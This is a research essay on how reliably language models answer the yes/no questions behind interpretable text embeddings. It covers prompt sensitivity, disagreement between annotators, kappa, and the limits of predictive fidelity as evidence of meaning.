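Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that asking a model to define a question's key term is a poor test of how it will interpret the question. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models whether particular examples were true instances of each concept. Even for concepts they had defined correctly, the models misclassified about 27% of the examples, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

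When a person defines a haiku correctly, we expect them to recognise one, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A model may define a haiku correctly and still fail to recognise one. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great.

In a separate test, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a new conversation which of the two it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 31%, but o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, did so only about 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 still misclassified about 24% of the examples in the main test, so much of its disagreement with the labels could come from applying the concepts consistently but differently from the labels. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model that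 writes its own examples can stick to clear ones, whereas the main test included examples that others had chosen.

The framework also assumes that each concept has one correct interpretation. This is reasonable for a Nash equilibrium in game theory, but less so for whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias, where some of the models' "errors" may have been borderline cases. The lesson for question-labelled dimensions is that a reader can't infer how the answering model assigned the 0s and 1s from its definition, even if the definition is good.

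### Is the sensitivity real?

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that the separators, capital letters and spacing in a prompt could greatly change how well a model performed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes this work and later results, including a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B. That model is from 2023, and gaps this large are a poor guide to current models.

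Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording also came from scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. Researchers often score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options, without letting it write an answer. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the model answered freely and another model judged whether the reply was right, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

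Accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The share of questions whose answers changed may be higher, since a model can replace one wrong answer with another. Each of these changes would matter for an embedding, because every answer is a value in the data.

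A scoring artefact can also become a real problem if the method that uses the answers scores them the same way. QA-Emb needs only the first word of a reply, so it could misread one that begins "The passage mentions". Purushothama and colleagues also used first-word probabilities, but compared them with the written replies. Only 14 of the 1,242 replies from one Llama model seemed not to fit the format, so scoring can't explain most of the inconsistency they found.

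In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue that strong models are still sensitive to how a question is written. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most damaging change of each type.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrase |
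|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5, which ran with almost no reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that this may have made the questions more standard and easier to answer. Typos hurt every model, but the questions in an embedding are usually free of typos, so the paraphrase results are more relevant.

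The effect of rewording also varies in other recent studies. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in the overall behaviour of four models across 262 paraphrased prompts. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal questions in the language of calm or distressed non-experts, and the effect on three frontier models ranged from almost none to significant. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score recorded attempts at a task, and reports that reasoning made GPT-5.1 more robust to paraphrases of the instruction but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less robust.

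These results suggest that older studies exaggerated the problem and that recent models are often stable on average. But an average can't show whether the answers to a particular question are stable for borderline inputs.

### From changed answers to changed conclusions

Small changes in a model's answers can affect the scientific claims that rest on them. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used various prompts to have 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science research. They used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than another's. About 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels even with the best models, and half differed with small models.

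By choosing among the models and a few paraphrases, a researcher who wanted a significant effect could produce one for 94% of hypotheses where the human labels showed none. In 68% of the cases with a real effect, some combination of model and paraphrase reversed its direction.

Yet the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion. The two findings are compatible because no style of prompt was much safer than the others overall, but someone testing a given hypothesis can try several and pick whichever gives the desired result. Baumann and colleagues also found that errors were most common, at nearly 70%, when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. A single answer is similarly unstable when the probability of a yes is close to one half. The same may be true of a question that QA-Emb's filter only narrowly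 keeps or discards, though none of these studies tested that.

### A test that separates noise from vagueness

A model's answer may change between paraphrases or runs because the model is unreliable or because the input is a borderline case. To find out which, researchers can ask each question in several wordings, several times each, and check whether the answers change on inputs that people also disagree about.

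For one input, let $p_j$ be the share of yes answers over repeated runs with paraphrase $j$, and let $\bar p$ be the average over all $m$ paraphrases. The total variation in the answers then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{j}p_j(1-p_j)}_{\text{between runs}}+\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{j}(p_j-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between paraphrases}} .$$

Suppose a model answers five paraphrases of a question about the sentence "We were younger then", four times each, and says yes 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0 times. The overall share of yeses is 0.6, so the variance is 0.24. Of this, 0.075 comes from differences between runs of the same paraphrase and 0.165 from differences between paraphrases. Wording matters more than chance here, although the split is rough with only four runs per paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues use a similar formula to separate hard questions from sensitive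 ones, but they ran each prompt only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from chance.

Variation in the model's answers can't by itself show whether a case is borderline. To find out, researchers need several people like the intended readers to answer the same question about the same inputs, which should include some clear cases. They can then compare the people's answers with the model's for each input.

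| The model's answers | People's answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Divided | A borderline case |
| Change | Nearly unanimous | Noise or a problem with the prompt |
| Stay the same | Divided | The model has a fixed boundary that only some people share |
| Stay the same | Nearly unanimous, and the same as the model's | A shared reading of this input |
| Stay the same | Nearly unanimous, but the opposite of the model's | An error or a different meaning |

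Suppose people disagree about 40 of 200 inputs. If the model's answers change on 30 of those 40 but on only 8 of the other 160, most of its inconsistency comes from borderline cases. If they change on about a fifth of the inputs in each group, noise is the better explanation.

The paraphrases also need checking. "Is time mentioned?" and "Is there a reference to a specific time?" are different questions, so a model that answers them differently may be right both times. It helps to have people answer some of the paraphrases too, and to ask those who hesitate whether they lack a fact.

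Overall agreement on a question is a poor substitute for this comparison. Goodall and colleagues found models were less accurate on features that people disagreed about, but Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. Purushothama and colleagues collected much of what the test requires, with nine wordings and about 30 human answers per scenario. But they compared the models' probabilities with the share of people who said yes, which doesn't directly show whether the models' answers changed on the scenarios that divided people.

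### What averaging can't remove

The usual way to handle inconsistent answers is to ask the question repeatedly and take the average or the majority. This works well against random errors. If a model gives the wrong answer to a clear case 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, the majority of 21 answers will almost never be wrong.

When the model is almost as likely to answer no as yes, it takes many repetitions for the majority answer to become stable. If each answer has a 55% chance of being yes, the majority of 21 answers is yes only about 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 only about 84%. With enough repetition, the majority settles on the answer this model is slightly more likely to give with these prompts, regardless of where the reader would draw the line.

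Taking the majority of a model's repeated answers can make disagreement with the reader more common. Suppose a model says yes to "We were younger then" 90% of the time, and the reader would say no. A single answer matches the reader's 10% of the time, but the majority of 21 answers almost never does, because voting removes the random errors that produced those matches.

Goodall and colleagues took the most common of ten answers from the open models and gained only 0.01 to 0.02 in F1, which suggests that most of the errors were not random. The benefit was larger in *ROBORMBENCH*, where models scored recorded attempts and averaging over paraphrases consistently reduced both the errors and the number of times a score crossed the line between failure and success. Benara and colleagues averaged over two models, which produces a compromise between the models' boundaries that has no particular connection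 to the reader's.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable were broadly similar to people's but less varied. On a question about the detention of immigrants, though, a randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen human answer about 94% of the time. Collecting more answers from the same models would measure this difference more precisely but would not reduce it.

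Using many different models may not help either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. The examiners and models agreed where the grading rules were explicit. But the rules did not say how to treat a missing legal citation, and two examiners read them one way while the third read them another. Both readings are coherent, according to the study. Twenty-two models graded in or near the range of the two examiners who agreed. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the third examiner, and not consistently. Averaging the grades from all 26 models would give a very steady result that barely reflects the third examiner's reading.

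## How much precision disagreement takes away

When two answerers draw the boundary of a question in different places, no precise reading of the question can match both of them. Their rate of disagreement alone determines how large the mismatch must be.

### Two answerers, one concept

Call a concept precise if it gives a definite yes or no for every input, as "contains a digit" does. Suppose answerers $a_1$ and $a_2$ give different answers for a share $d$ of the inputs, and someone proposes a precise concept $c$ as the meaning of the question. Wherever the answerers differ, one said yes and the other no, so $c$ contradicts exactly one of them. Wherever they agree, $c$ contradicts both or neither. Adding up the contradictions gives

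$$P(c\neq a_1)+P(c\neq a_2)=d+2P(a_1=a_2\neq c)\ \ge\ d .$$

At least one of the two error rates must therefore be $d/2$ or more. If two people differ about whether 100 of 1,000 texts mention time, any precise definition of "mentions time" will differ from at least one person's answers on 50 or more texts. A definition that matches one person's answers exactly will differ from the other's on all 100. "Error" here means only a difference between the definition and a person's answer, so neither person has to be mistaken.

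Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, uses similar reasoning to check experts when nobody has the answer key. Two experts who disagree on a test can't both be entirely correct, but if they agree completely, any score is still possible, including zero. He cites a benchmark in which people compared pairs of chatbot replies and agreed 80% of the time. If every comparison has a correct answer, their average accuracy is at most 90%.

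In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove a similar limit for larger groups. They assume that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. The average accuracy of a large group then can't exceed roughly the square root of its average agreement, so 80% agreement limits average accuracy to about 89%. Both results set only an upper limit on fit, so agreement doesn't guarantee a good fit.

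### A whole population of answerers

A question usually has many potential readers. Let $p(x)$ be the share of them who would say yes to input $x$. A concept that says yes to $x$ contradicts a share $1-p(x)$ of these people, and one that says no contradicts a share $p(x)$. The best a precise concept can do is side with the majority every time, which leaves a mean error of

$$E\big[\min(p(x),\,1-p(x))\big],$$

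where $E$ is the average over inputs. Two people chosen at random disagree at the rate $E[2p(x)(1-p(x))]$.

If 800 of 1,000 texts are clear to everyone and the other 200 split people evenly, two random people disagree on about half of the 200, or 10% of all the texts. The best concept contradicts half the population on each of the 200, so its mean error is also 10%, twice the $d/2$ from before. A concept made for two particular people can match each of them on half the texts they disagree on, but that doesn't help it fit anyone else.

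The same rate of disagreement can occur with a lower minimum error. If one person in ten dissents on each of 556 texts and nobody dissents on the rest, two random people again disagree about 10% of the time, but the best concept has a mean error of 5.6%. In general, the minimum lies between half the disagreement rate and all of it. Researchers need to know how people split on each text to locate it more exactly.

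Machine-learning researchers call this formula the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve when the same input can have different labels. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, credit it to a 1968 paper by Cover. A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other, because $\min(p,1-p)$ is never larger than $2p(1-p)$.

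Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, demonstrated this with simulated annotators who chose labels partly at random. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16, while a model trained on their labels reached about 0.35 with them. If yes and no are equally common, the annotators disagreed with each other on 42% of inputs, and the model disagreed with them on about 33%. So human agreement is not a strict ceiling on a model's accuracy, although low agreement did predict low accuracy in the simulations. The model could do worse than the annotators when it lacked information they used. Even with all the information, it disagreed with an annotator on about a third of the inputs.

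The minimum applies when a single concept is used for everyone. Suppose people disagree about the 200 texts because half of the people use "complex" in the schoolbook sense and the other half use it to mean "hard to follow". Two precise concepts could then describe everyone's answers without error, as long as the reader knew which one each person was using. If each person has a slightly different cutoff instead, two concepts won't be enough.

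### Estimating the minimum from real answers

Nobody knows $p(x)$ exactly, so researchers estimate it from a sample of people. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) take the smaller of the share of yeses and the share of noes for each item, then average these values over all items. McCloskey and Glucksberg's finding that 17% of answers went against the majority is an estimate of this kind. Even the best precise versions of their categories would contradict a typical student on about one in six pairs from their list.

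Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate tends to be too low when few people answer. The shortfall is largest when people are evenly split. Three people who judge an evenly split text will all agree a quarter of the time by chance, which gives an estimate of zero. Otherwise one of them dissents, which gives an estimate of one third. The average estimate is therefore 0.25, when the true value is 0.5. With 30 people, it rises to 0.43. For a text on which one person in ten dissents, three people give an average estimate of 0.09, close to the true 0.10.

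Careless answers push the estimate up. If everyone agrees about a text but each person ticks the wrong box 5% of the time, the estimate will be about 5% instead of zero. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by estimating how often people depart from their usual answer, using questions they answered more than once. The paper applies the method to judgements of whether online comments are toxic. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, models score up to 0.95 against the combined label for each comment. Against individual people's usual answers, even a classifier that reproduced every combined label would score only 0.73. The correction made little difference for tasks such as recognising objects in pictures, where people mostly agree.

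The people also need to see the same material as the answerer. Ushio and colleagues describe a set of images for which the estimated minimum error was higher than an actual model's error, which should be impossible. The people whose answers went into the estimate had seen only shrunken versions of the images, whereas the original labels effectively came from the full-sized ones. QA-Emb's ten-word snippets create a similar risk, since people who read only a snippet would probably disagree more than people who had heard the story.

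A model's probabilities are a risky substitute for a panel of people, even when they are well calibrated. Good calibration means, for example, that about 20% of the texts the model rates at 20% get a yes. Suppose people agree completely about every text and say yes to a fifth of them. A model that gives every text a 20% chance of a yes is perfectly calibrated, but the minimum error calculated from its probabilities would be 20%, when the true minimum is zero.

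### Why 89% agreement can give a kappa of 0.57

The two experts in the ritual study by Goodall and colleagues gave the same answer 89% of the time, averaged over six features, yet their average kappa was only 0.57. Kappa subtracts the matches expected by chance, and chance produces many matches when nearly every answer is no. Suppose two answerers, A and B, each say yes to 150 of 1,000 texts and differ on 110:

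| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 95 | 55 |
| A says no | 55 | 795 |

If they had answered independently at these rates, they would have matched on $0.15^2+0.85^2=74.5\%$ of the texts. Kappa is therefore

$$\kappa=\frac{0.89-0.745}{1-0.745}\approx 0.57 .$$

If yes and no had been equally common, the same 89% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.78. The table is only an illustration, because the published figures are averages and the features differed widely.

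Most of the agreement in the table is about texts that get a no. Of the 150 texts to which A says yes, B rejects 55, or 37%. For a reader who interprets a dimension by picturing texts that get a yes, this 37% matters more than the 89% overall agreement. The best concept for these two answerers has a mean error of 5.5%, which is substantial when only 15% of the texts get a yes.

Someone who always answers no can look like a good annotator by raw agreement. In an example from the University of York's *Cohen's Kappa*, such a person matches a colleague 80% of the time because the colleague says no to 80 of 100 cases, but their kappa is zero. Gordon and colleagues describe annotators who labelled 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. A majority called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but the annotators unanimously called only 1.3% hate speech, so roughly three quarters of that 5% had at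 least one dissenter.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) sorted failures of OpenAI and Anthropic models by the stage where they occurred. The classifications matched 95.1% of the time, but more than 96% of each company's failures were at the first stage, so chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement. Kappa was 0.29. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models agreed on most answers because they rarely used one of the labels, but they didn't agree about which answers should get that label.

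Kappa can also make good answerers look bad. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, nearly always on a yes, but had a kappa of 0.18. Rearranging the data so that they agreed equally often on yes and no, with the total unchanged, raised kappa to 0.77. A formula in the University of York notes shows the same effect. If two observers are each right 95% of the time, kappa is 0.81 when half the cases are truly yes, but only 0.45 when 5% are.

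Critics also object to the way kappa models chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that two raters may give mostly the same answer because they correctly recognise that most cases deserve it, and kappa gives them no credit for this. A low kappa is therefore weak evidence that people understand a question differently, unless we also know how common yes is. If both answerers say yes at the same rate $y$, then

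$$d=2y(1-y)(1-\kappa),$$

so anyone who publishes kappa and the yes rate also lets readers recover the raw disagreement, which is what the minimum error depends on.

### Twenty-nine questions at once

Small disagreements add up over a list such as QA-Emb's set of 29 questions. Suppose two answerers disagree on each question for 10% of texts, and a disagreement on one question makes a disagreement on another no more likely. The probability that they give identical lists of answers for a text is

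$$0.9^{29}\approx 0.047,$$

or about 5%. On average, they differ on 2.9 of the 29 questions. A rate of 10% is realistic even for answerers that ought to be alike. When Benara and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate LLaMA-3 8B's answers to QA-Emb's full set of questions, it matched 88.5% of them on new snippets.

Many uses can tolerate a few different answers, so identical lists are a strict test. Another way to measure the loss is to ask how much one answerer's column reveals about the other's. If yes and no are equally common and the two always agree, each answer provides one bit of information about its counterpart. If one answer in ten is flipped at random, equally often in each direction, what remains is

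$$1+0.1\log_2 0.1+0.9\log_2 0.9\approx 0.53\text{ bits.}$$

Ten per cent disagreement removes almost half the information because nothing in the column shows which answers are unreliable. In the example with 200 evenly split texts, marking those texts as borderline would preserve 0.8 bits per answer on average, with a full bit for each clear text and none for the others. The loss is proportionally larger when yes answers are rare. In the table with 150 yeses, one answerer's column contains 0.61 bits per text but provides only 0.17 bits about the other's.

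In practice, disagreements probably aren't independent. A snippet that starts and stops mid-sentence can be hard to judge on many questions at once. If all the disagreements fell on the same tenth of the texts, two answerers would give identical lists for 90% of texts and opposite answers to every question for the rest. If instead half the texts were clear and the other half had a 20% disagreement rate on each question, the lists would be identical for about half the texts. In all these cases, the average number of differences is still 2.9 and the bound for each question is unchanged. Clustering only changes how the differences are spread across texts, so a reader may be able to trust the whole list for most texts and little of it for a few.

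Two answerers can also disagree in the same direction on many questions. If one demands explicit evidence and the other accepts hints, the stricter one will answer yes less often. When a method adds up answers, these differences accumulate instead of partly canceling. Overlapping questions make this worse. With QA-Emb's two location questions, a single disagreement over what counts as specific can change two coordinates.

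### Weaker correlations

Brain-imaging researchers interpret a question through its statistical relation to the recordings, and inconsistent answers usually weaken that relation. The University of York notes describe kappa as a form of intraclass correlation, which measures how closely repeated measurements match. When two answerers say yes equally often, kappa equals the ordinary correlation between their answers, coded as 0s and 1s.

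Suppose each answerer's column $a$ reflects the population's share of yeses $p$ plus personal deviations that have nothing to do with the brain response $Y$. Then

$$\operatorname{corr}(a,Y)=\sqrt{\kappa}\,\operatorname{corr}(p,Y),$$

where $\kappa$ is the kappa between two such answerers. With a kappa of 0.57, a correlation of 0.20 between the brain response and the population's average answer shrinks to 0.15 when a single answerer supplies the column. A weak result may therefore mean that people answer the question differently, and not that the brain region is indifferent to the topic. Averaging over many such answerers would recover most of the lost correlation.

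The formula fails if the deviations relate to the brain response. For example, if a model treats any number as a mention of time and a voxel responds to numbers, the model's column could predict the voxel better than people's answers would, for a reason the label doesn't describe.

Replacing the answerer could also change a result more than the agreement rate suggests. If two columns correlate at 0.8 and the first correlates at 0.3 with a voxel, the second's correlation with that voxel could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.81. Such extremes are unlikely, but correlations in this field are small, so researchers should repeat the analysis with the second column before assuming that the result will hold.

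### Defining a dimension by one named model

The minimum error depends on the inputs. If the 200 evenly split texts were in a collection of 10,000 and the rest were clear, the minimum would be 1%, but it would be 50% if the collection contained only those 200. A figure from podcast stories therefore can't be assumed to hold for clinical notes.

The bound also applies only if the concept has to fit more than one answerer. A researcher can avoid the bound by defining the dimension as one model's answer to "Does the input mention time?", with a fixed prompt and a temperature of 0. The concept is then the model's answer function, so the model's error is zero, and even "We were younger then" has an exact value. If the model's weights are public, other researchers can reproduce the column, apart from occasional rounding differences.

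Benara and colleagues came close to this by naming the exact versions of their two models and publishing the prompts. But each coordinate averages the answers from two models and two prompts, so it can be 0.5, a value that no yes/no concept can reproduce.

It is legitimate in science to define a quantity by an instrument, such as defining temperature as the reading on a particular thermometer. Those readings are useful to other people because other good thermometers show nearly the same number. A column of answers from one model is useful in the same way only if other answerers largely agree with it, so defining a quantity by that model's answers doesn't avoid the problem of disagreement.

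The definition also doesn't change how a reader understands the words. If a reader disagrees with the model on 10% of texts, their predictions of its answers from the question will still be wrong on 10% of them. To know the value for a borderline text, they have to run the model. The 212th coordinate of an opaque embedding has an exact definition of this kind too, since anyone with the network can run it and read off the 212th number. Unlike the embedding coordinate, a question lets a person predict the value without running anything, but those predictions are only as accurate as the person's agreement with the model.

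A researcher who settles on one model can measure this agreement and publish it with the label. For example, the label could be "LLaMA-3 8B's answers, which matched those of 20 readers 91% of the time on 300 podcast snippets." A brain map made from that column would show where activity follows LLaMA-3 8B's answers about whether a snippet mentions time. Whether it also shows where activity follows the answers a reader would give depends largely on the 9% that didn't match, especially if yes answers are rare.

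## Why good prediction does not show a shared reading

The papers on QA-Emb, CQG-MBQA and QIME report predictive fidelity, meaning how well the system's answers predict a brain response or sort texts by topic, or how closely a model that needs less compute reproduces them. They don't report how often readers would give the same answers as the system. A column of answers can predict well even if readers would have answered many of the questions differently, so a high score doesn't show that the 1s and 0s mean what readers would expect from the questions.

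### The weights adapt to the answers

A column helps a predictor if it carries information about the target, whatever its label. Suppose a model misunderstood "Does the input mention time?" so badly that it always gave the opposite of a person's answer. The regression would give the column a weight of the same size with the opposite sign, and its predictions would be exactly the same as if the model had understood the question.

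Anyone who looked at a few answers would notice a complete reversal. A partial difference is harder to spot. Suppose a voxel responds as follows to four equally common kinds of snippet, and two answerers, A and B, answer the question about time:

| Snippet | Voxel response | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock time ("at 10:30") | 2 | yes | yes |
| A loose reference to time ("when we were younger") | 1 | yes | no |
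| A number that isn't a time ("three miles") | 1 | no | yes |
| None of these | 0 | no | no |

For both answerers, the average response is 1.5 after a yes and 0.5 after a no, so the regression gives each column a weight of 1, and each column explains half of the variation in the response. Yet a reader who answers like A agrees with B on only half the snippets, a kappa of 0. The accuracy of the prediction and the weight are the same whether A or B supplied the column.

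Correlations in brain imaging are so low that they hardly limit how much two columns can differ. If two columns each correlate at 0.12 with a voxel, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from about −0.97 to 1.

Prediction can still provide some evidence about meaning when earlier research suggests where an effect should appear. Benara and colleagues found that the weights for their question about a physical environment or setting picked out brain areas already known to respond to places. Answers unrelated to places would be unlikely to produce that map, so the models probably answered the question roughly as people would. But the map would probably look much the same whether the models answered yes or no for the phrase "in there".

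### Changing one answer in nine

QA-Emb includes an unintended test of how much wrong answers matter. Benara and colleagues trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, to imitate LLaMA-3 8B's answers on about 123,000 snippets. On 4,594 snippets from two new stories, RoBERTa matched 88.5% of LLaMA-3's answers, so the two models disagreed on about 78 of the 674 questions for an average snippet.

The brain predictions hardly changed. In this comparison, their correlation with the recordings was 0.114 for the full method, 0.111 with RoBERTa's yes/no answers, and 0.113 with RoBERTa's probabilities of a yes. For one of the three listeners, these probabilities predicted better than the original answers (0.142 against 0.136).

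The paper's explanation is that each prediction draws on many questions and many snippets, so individual errors have little effect. This is plausible, and a formula for averages shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose $k$ questions ask about nearly the same property, and the answers to each have a kappa of $\kappa$ between answerers. If the answerers' deviations are independent across questions, the average of the $k$ columns has a reliability of

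$$\frac{k\kappa}{1+(k-1)\kappa}.$$

A single column with a kappa of 0.57 keeps $\sqrt{0.57}$, or 75%, of the correlation that the population's average answer would have. Ten such columns together have a reliability of 0.93 and keep 96%. The prediction is then nearly as good as it could be, but a reader interpreting one of the ten questions still relies on a column with a kappa of 0.57.

QA-Emb's questions seem to overlap a great deal, since going from 376 questions to 674 raised the average correlation only from 0.111 to 0.116. Changing the answering model had a modest effect too. With all 674 questions, Mistral-7B's answers gave a correlation of 0.105, and LLaMA-3 8B's gave 0.112 or 0.114, depending on the prompt. The paper doesn't report how often the two models gave the same answer, and that can't be inferred from these scores.

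A good prediction may also have little to do with the content of the language. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) compared representations from language models with electrical and magnetic recordings of people's brains. The controls included random numbers and copies of the model's own features shifted in time. The real features predicted better than a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but they did not also beat the best control in any of them. The method detected known effects, such as responses to the start of a word, so it was not too strict to find real effects.

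Jia did not test question-labelled dimensions or use QA-Emb's recordings, so QA-Emb might pass the same controls. But the risk is similar. If people speak faster when they act out dialogue, a column for "Does the sentence include dialogue?" could predict a voxel that responds only to the speed of speech.

### What 96% accuracy measures

Sun and colleagues report that the classifiers in CQG-MBQA are 96% accurate. They counted a classifier's answer as correct if it matched GPT-4o-mini's, so the figure doesn't measure agreement with any person's reading of the questions. If GPT-4o-mini gave the same answers as a particular reader 85% of the time, the classifiers could match that reader anywhere from 81% to 89% of the time. We can't work out from the 96% how often GPT-4o-mini actually agrees with that reader.

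The classifiers' accuracy is also less impressive as a measure of imitation than it sounds. GPT-4o-mini answered no in 88% of the 958,734 test cases, so a classifier that always answered no would have been 88% accurate. The trained classifiers answered yes in 97% of the cases where GPT-4o-mini did, but GPT-4o-mini had answered no in 26% of the cases where they answered yes. The classifiers answered yes about 30% more often than GPT-4o-mini, probably because the training gave the rare yes answers about 7.5 times as much weight as the no answers. The 26% would probably be higher for randomly chosen texts, because the researchers took most of their texts from topics close to each question, where yes is more common.

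Sun and colleagues illustrate the embedding with the title of a study that found cocoa improved cognitive function, blood pressure and metabolism in elderly people. The embedding records a yes for "Is the research aimed at understanding or treating neurological conditions?", which they present as a subtle distinction from a similar study about chocolate and blood pressure. A reader could object that aging is not a neurological condition. The embedding also records a no for whether the text focuses on the effects of a specific disease or disorder, which makes the yes harder to interpret.

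The paper measures interpretability separately, with a score called cognitive load. The score is the number of questions answered yes (a 1 in the embedding) for both texts in a pair, and lower is better. This is a reasonable measure of effort, but it doesn't measure whether the user would agree with the answers. An embedding of all 0s would have a perfect score. Raising the threshold for a yes also improves the score, even if it removes yeses that every reader would have given.

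### Better scores without answers

The version of QIME that switches on the 256 questions most similar to a text did better than the version with trained classifiers. Tang and colleagues also tested a third version, which chooses its 256 questions one at a time and penalises candidates that resemble those already chosen. The table gives the versions' average scores, where higher is better.

| Version of QIME | Grouping texts by topic | Similarity of sentences | Search |
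|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifiers | 43.61 | 61.88 | 32.15 |
| Most similar questions | 44.88 | 75.60 | 38.03 |
| Similar but varied questions | 44.90 | 79.66 | 41.10 |

The third version scored best, but its values are the hardest to read as answers. Suppose two questions mean almost the same thing and the correct answer to both is yes for a given text. Once the system has switched on one, the penalty meant to keep the list varied may leave the other at 0, and a reader who takes that 0 as a no will be wrong.

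Most of the information probably comes from MedEmbed, the opaque embedding that QIME uses to measure the similarity between a text and a question. On its own, MedEmbed did better than all three versions at sentence similarity and search. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answering the questions, because the classifiers may have been poorly trained and the versions also differ in how many 1s they produce. But it shows that these benchmarks can't be used to check the answers, since a system can do well on them without answering any questions.

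The "similar questions" versions could still be interpretable if researchers labelled them with what a 1 actually means, for example "This question is relevant to the text". They would then have to test whether readers agree about relevance, which is also vague.

LDIR, an older kind of embedding, is an extreme example. It describes a text by its similarity to 500 reference texts instead of by answers to questions. For the note about a patient with lung cancer and chest pain, Tang and colleagues found that LDIR's third-strongest dimension was a passage about people born under the star sign Cancer. Readers would not accept that as a description of the patient, yet LDIR scored higher than QIME's classifiers on both sentence similarity (79.30) and search (39.13).

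A low threshold may have worked best for Oda and colleagues for a similar reason. Suppose a classifier gives a search query a 35% chance of a yes to some question, and gives the passage that answers the query a 40% chance. A threshold of 0.5 gives both a 0 and loses the faint resemblance between them, while a threshold of 0.3 gives both a 1 and brings them closer together. This helps the search even if a person would say no for both. If the probabilities are accurate and evenly spread between 0.3 and 0.5, about 60% of the yeses added by lowering the threshold go to texts for which the language model that the classifier imitates would say no.

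Odd answers occur at higher thresholds too. With a threshold of 0.5, Oda and colleagues' system recorded a yes for the query "what level is blood pressure too low" when the question was whether "the article" is likely to be used in academic settings or coursework. The medical passage that answers the query also got a yes, so this coordinate helped to match the two. But few people would describe a seven-word search query as an article or as course material.

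### Letting people do the labelling

A more direct test is to have people and the model label the same inputs, then compare the labels. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpretability from the Ground Up* for AnalyticScore, which marks short exam answers by American schoolchildren.

For each exam question, GPT-4.1 reads a large sample of students' answers and usually lists 15 statements that many of them contain, such as "Pythons are generalists". Another model then labels whether each student's answer contains a direct paraphrase of each statement, a partial one or none. A regression uses marks given by people to learn separate points for each label of each statement, then adds up an answer's points and converts the total into a mark. If the model often labels a paraphrase "partial" where a person would label it "direct", the regression can give more points for "partial".

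Seven people, including two of the paper's authors, labelled 50 pairs of a statement and a student's answer in each of three areas. All seven had advanced academic training and teaching experience. They followed essentially the same instructions as the models and did not see the models' labels. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.67 and 0.72. The researchers then compared each model's labels with the majority label from the seven people.

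The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini and for a small Llama model trained to imitate the labels of OpenAI's o4-mini. Both accuracy and agreement are quadratic weighted kappas, which suit ordered labels because they weight a two-step gap four times as heavily as a one-step gap.

| | Science | Reading: information | Reading: literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of marks, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
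| Accuracy of marks, Llama | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| "Direct" labels, GPT-4.1-mini | 7.6% | 9.7% | 2.6% |
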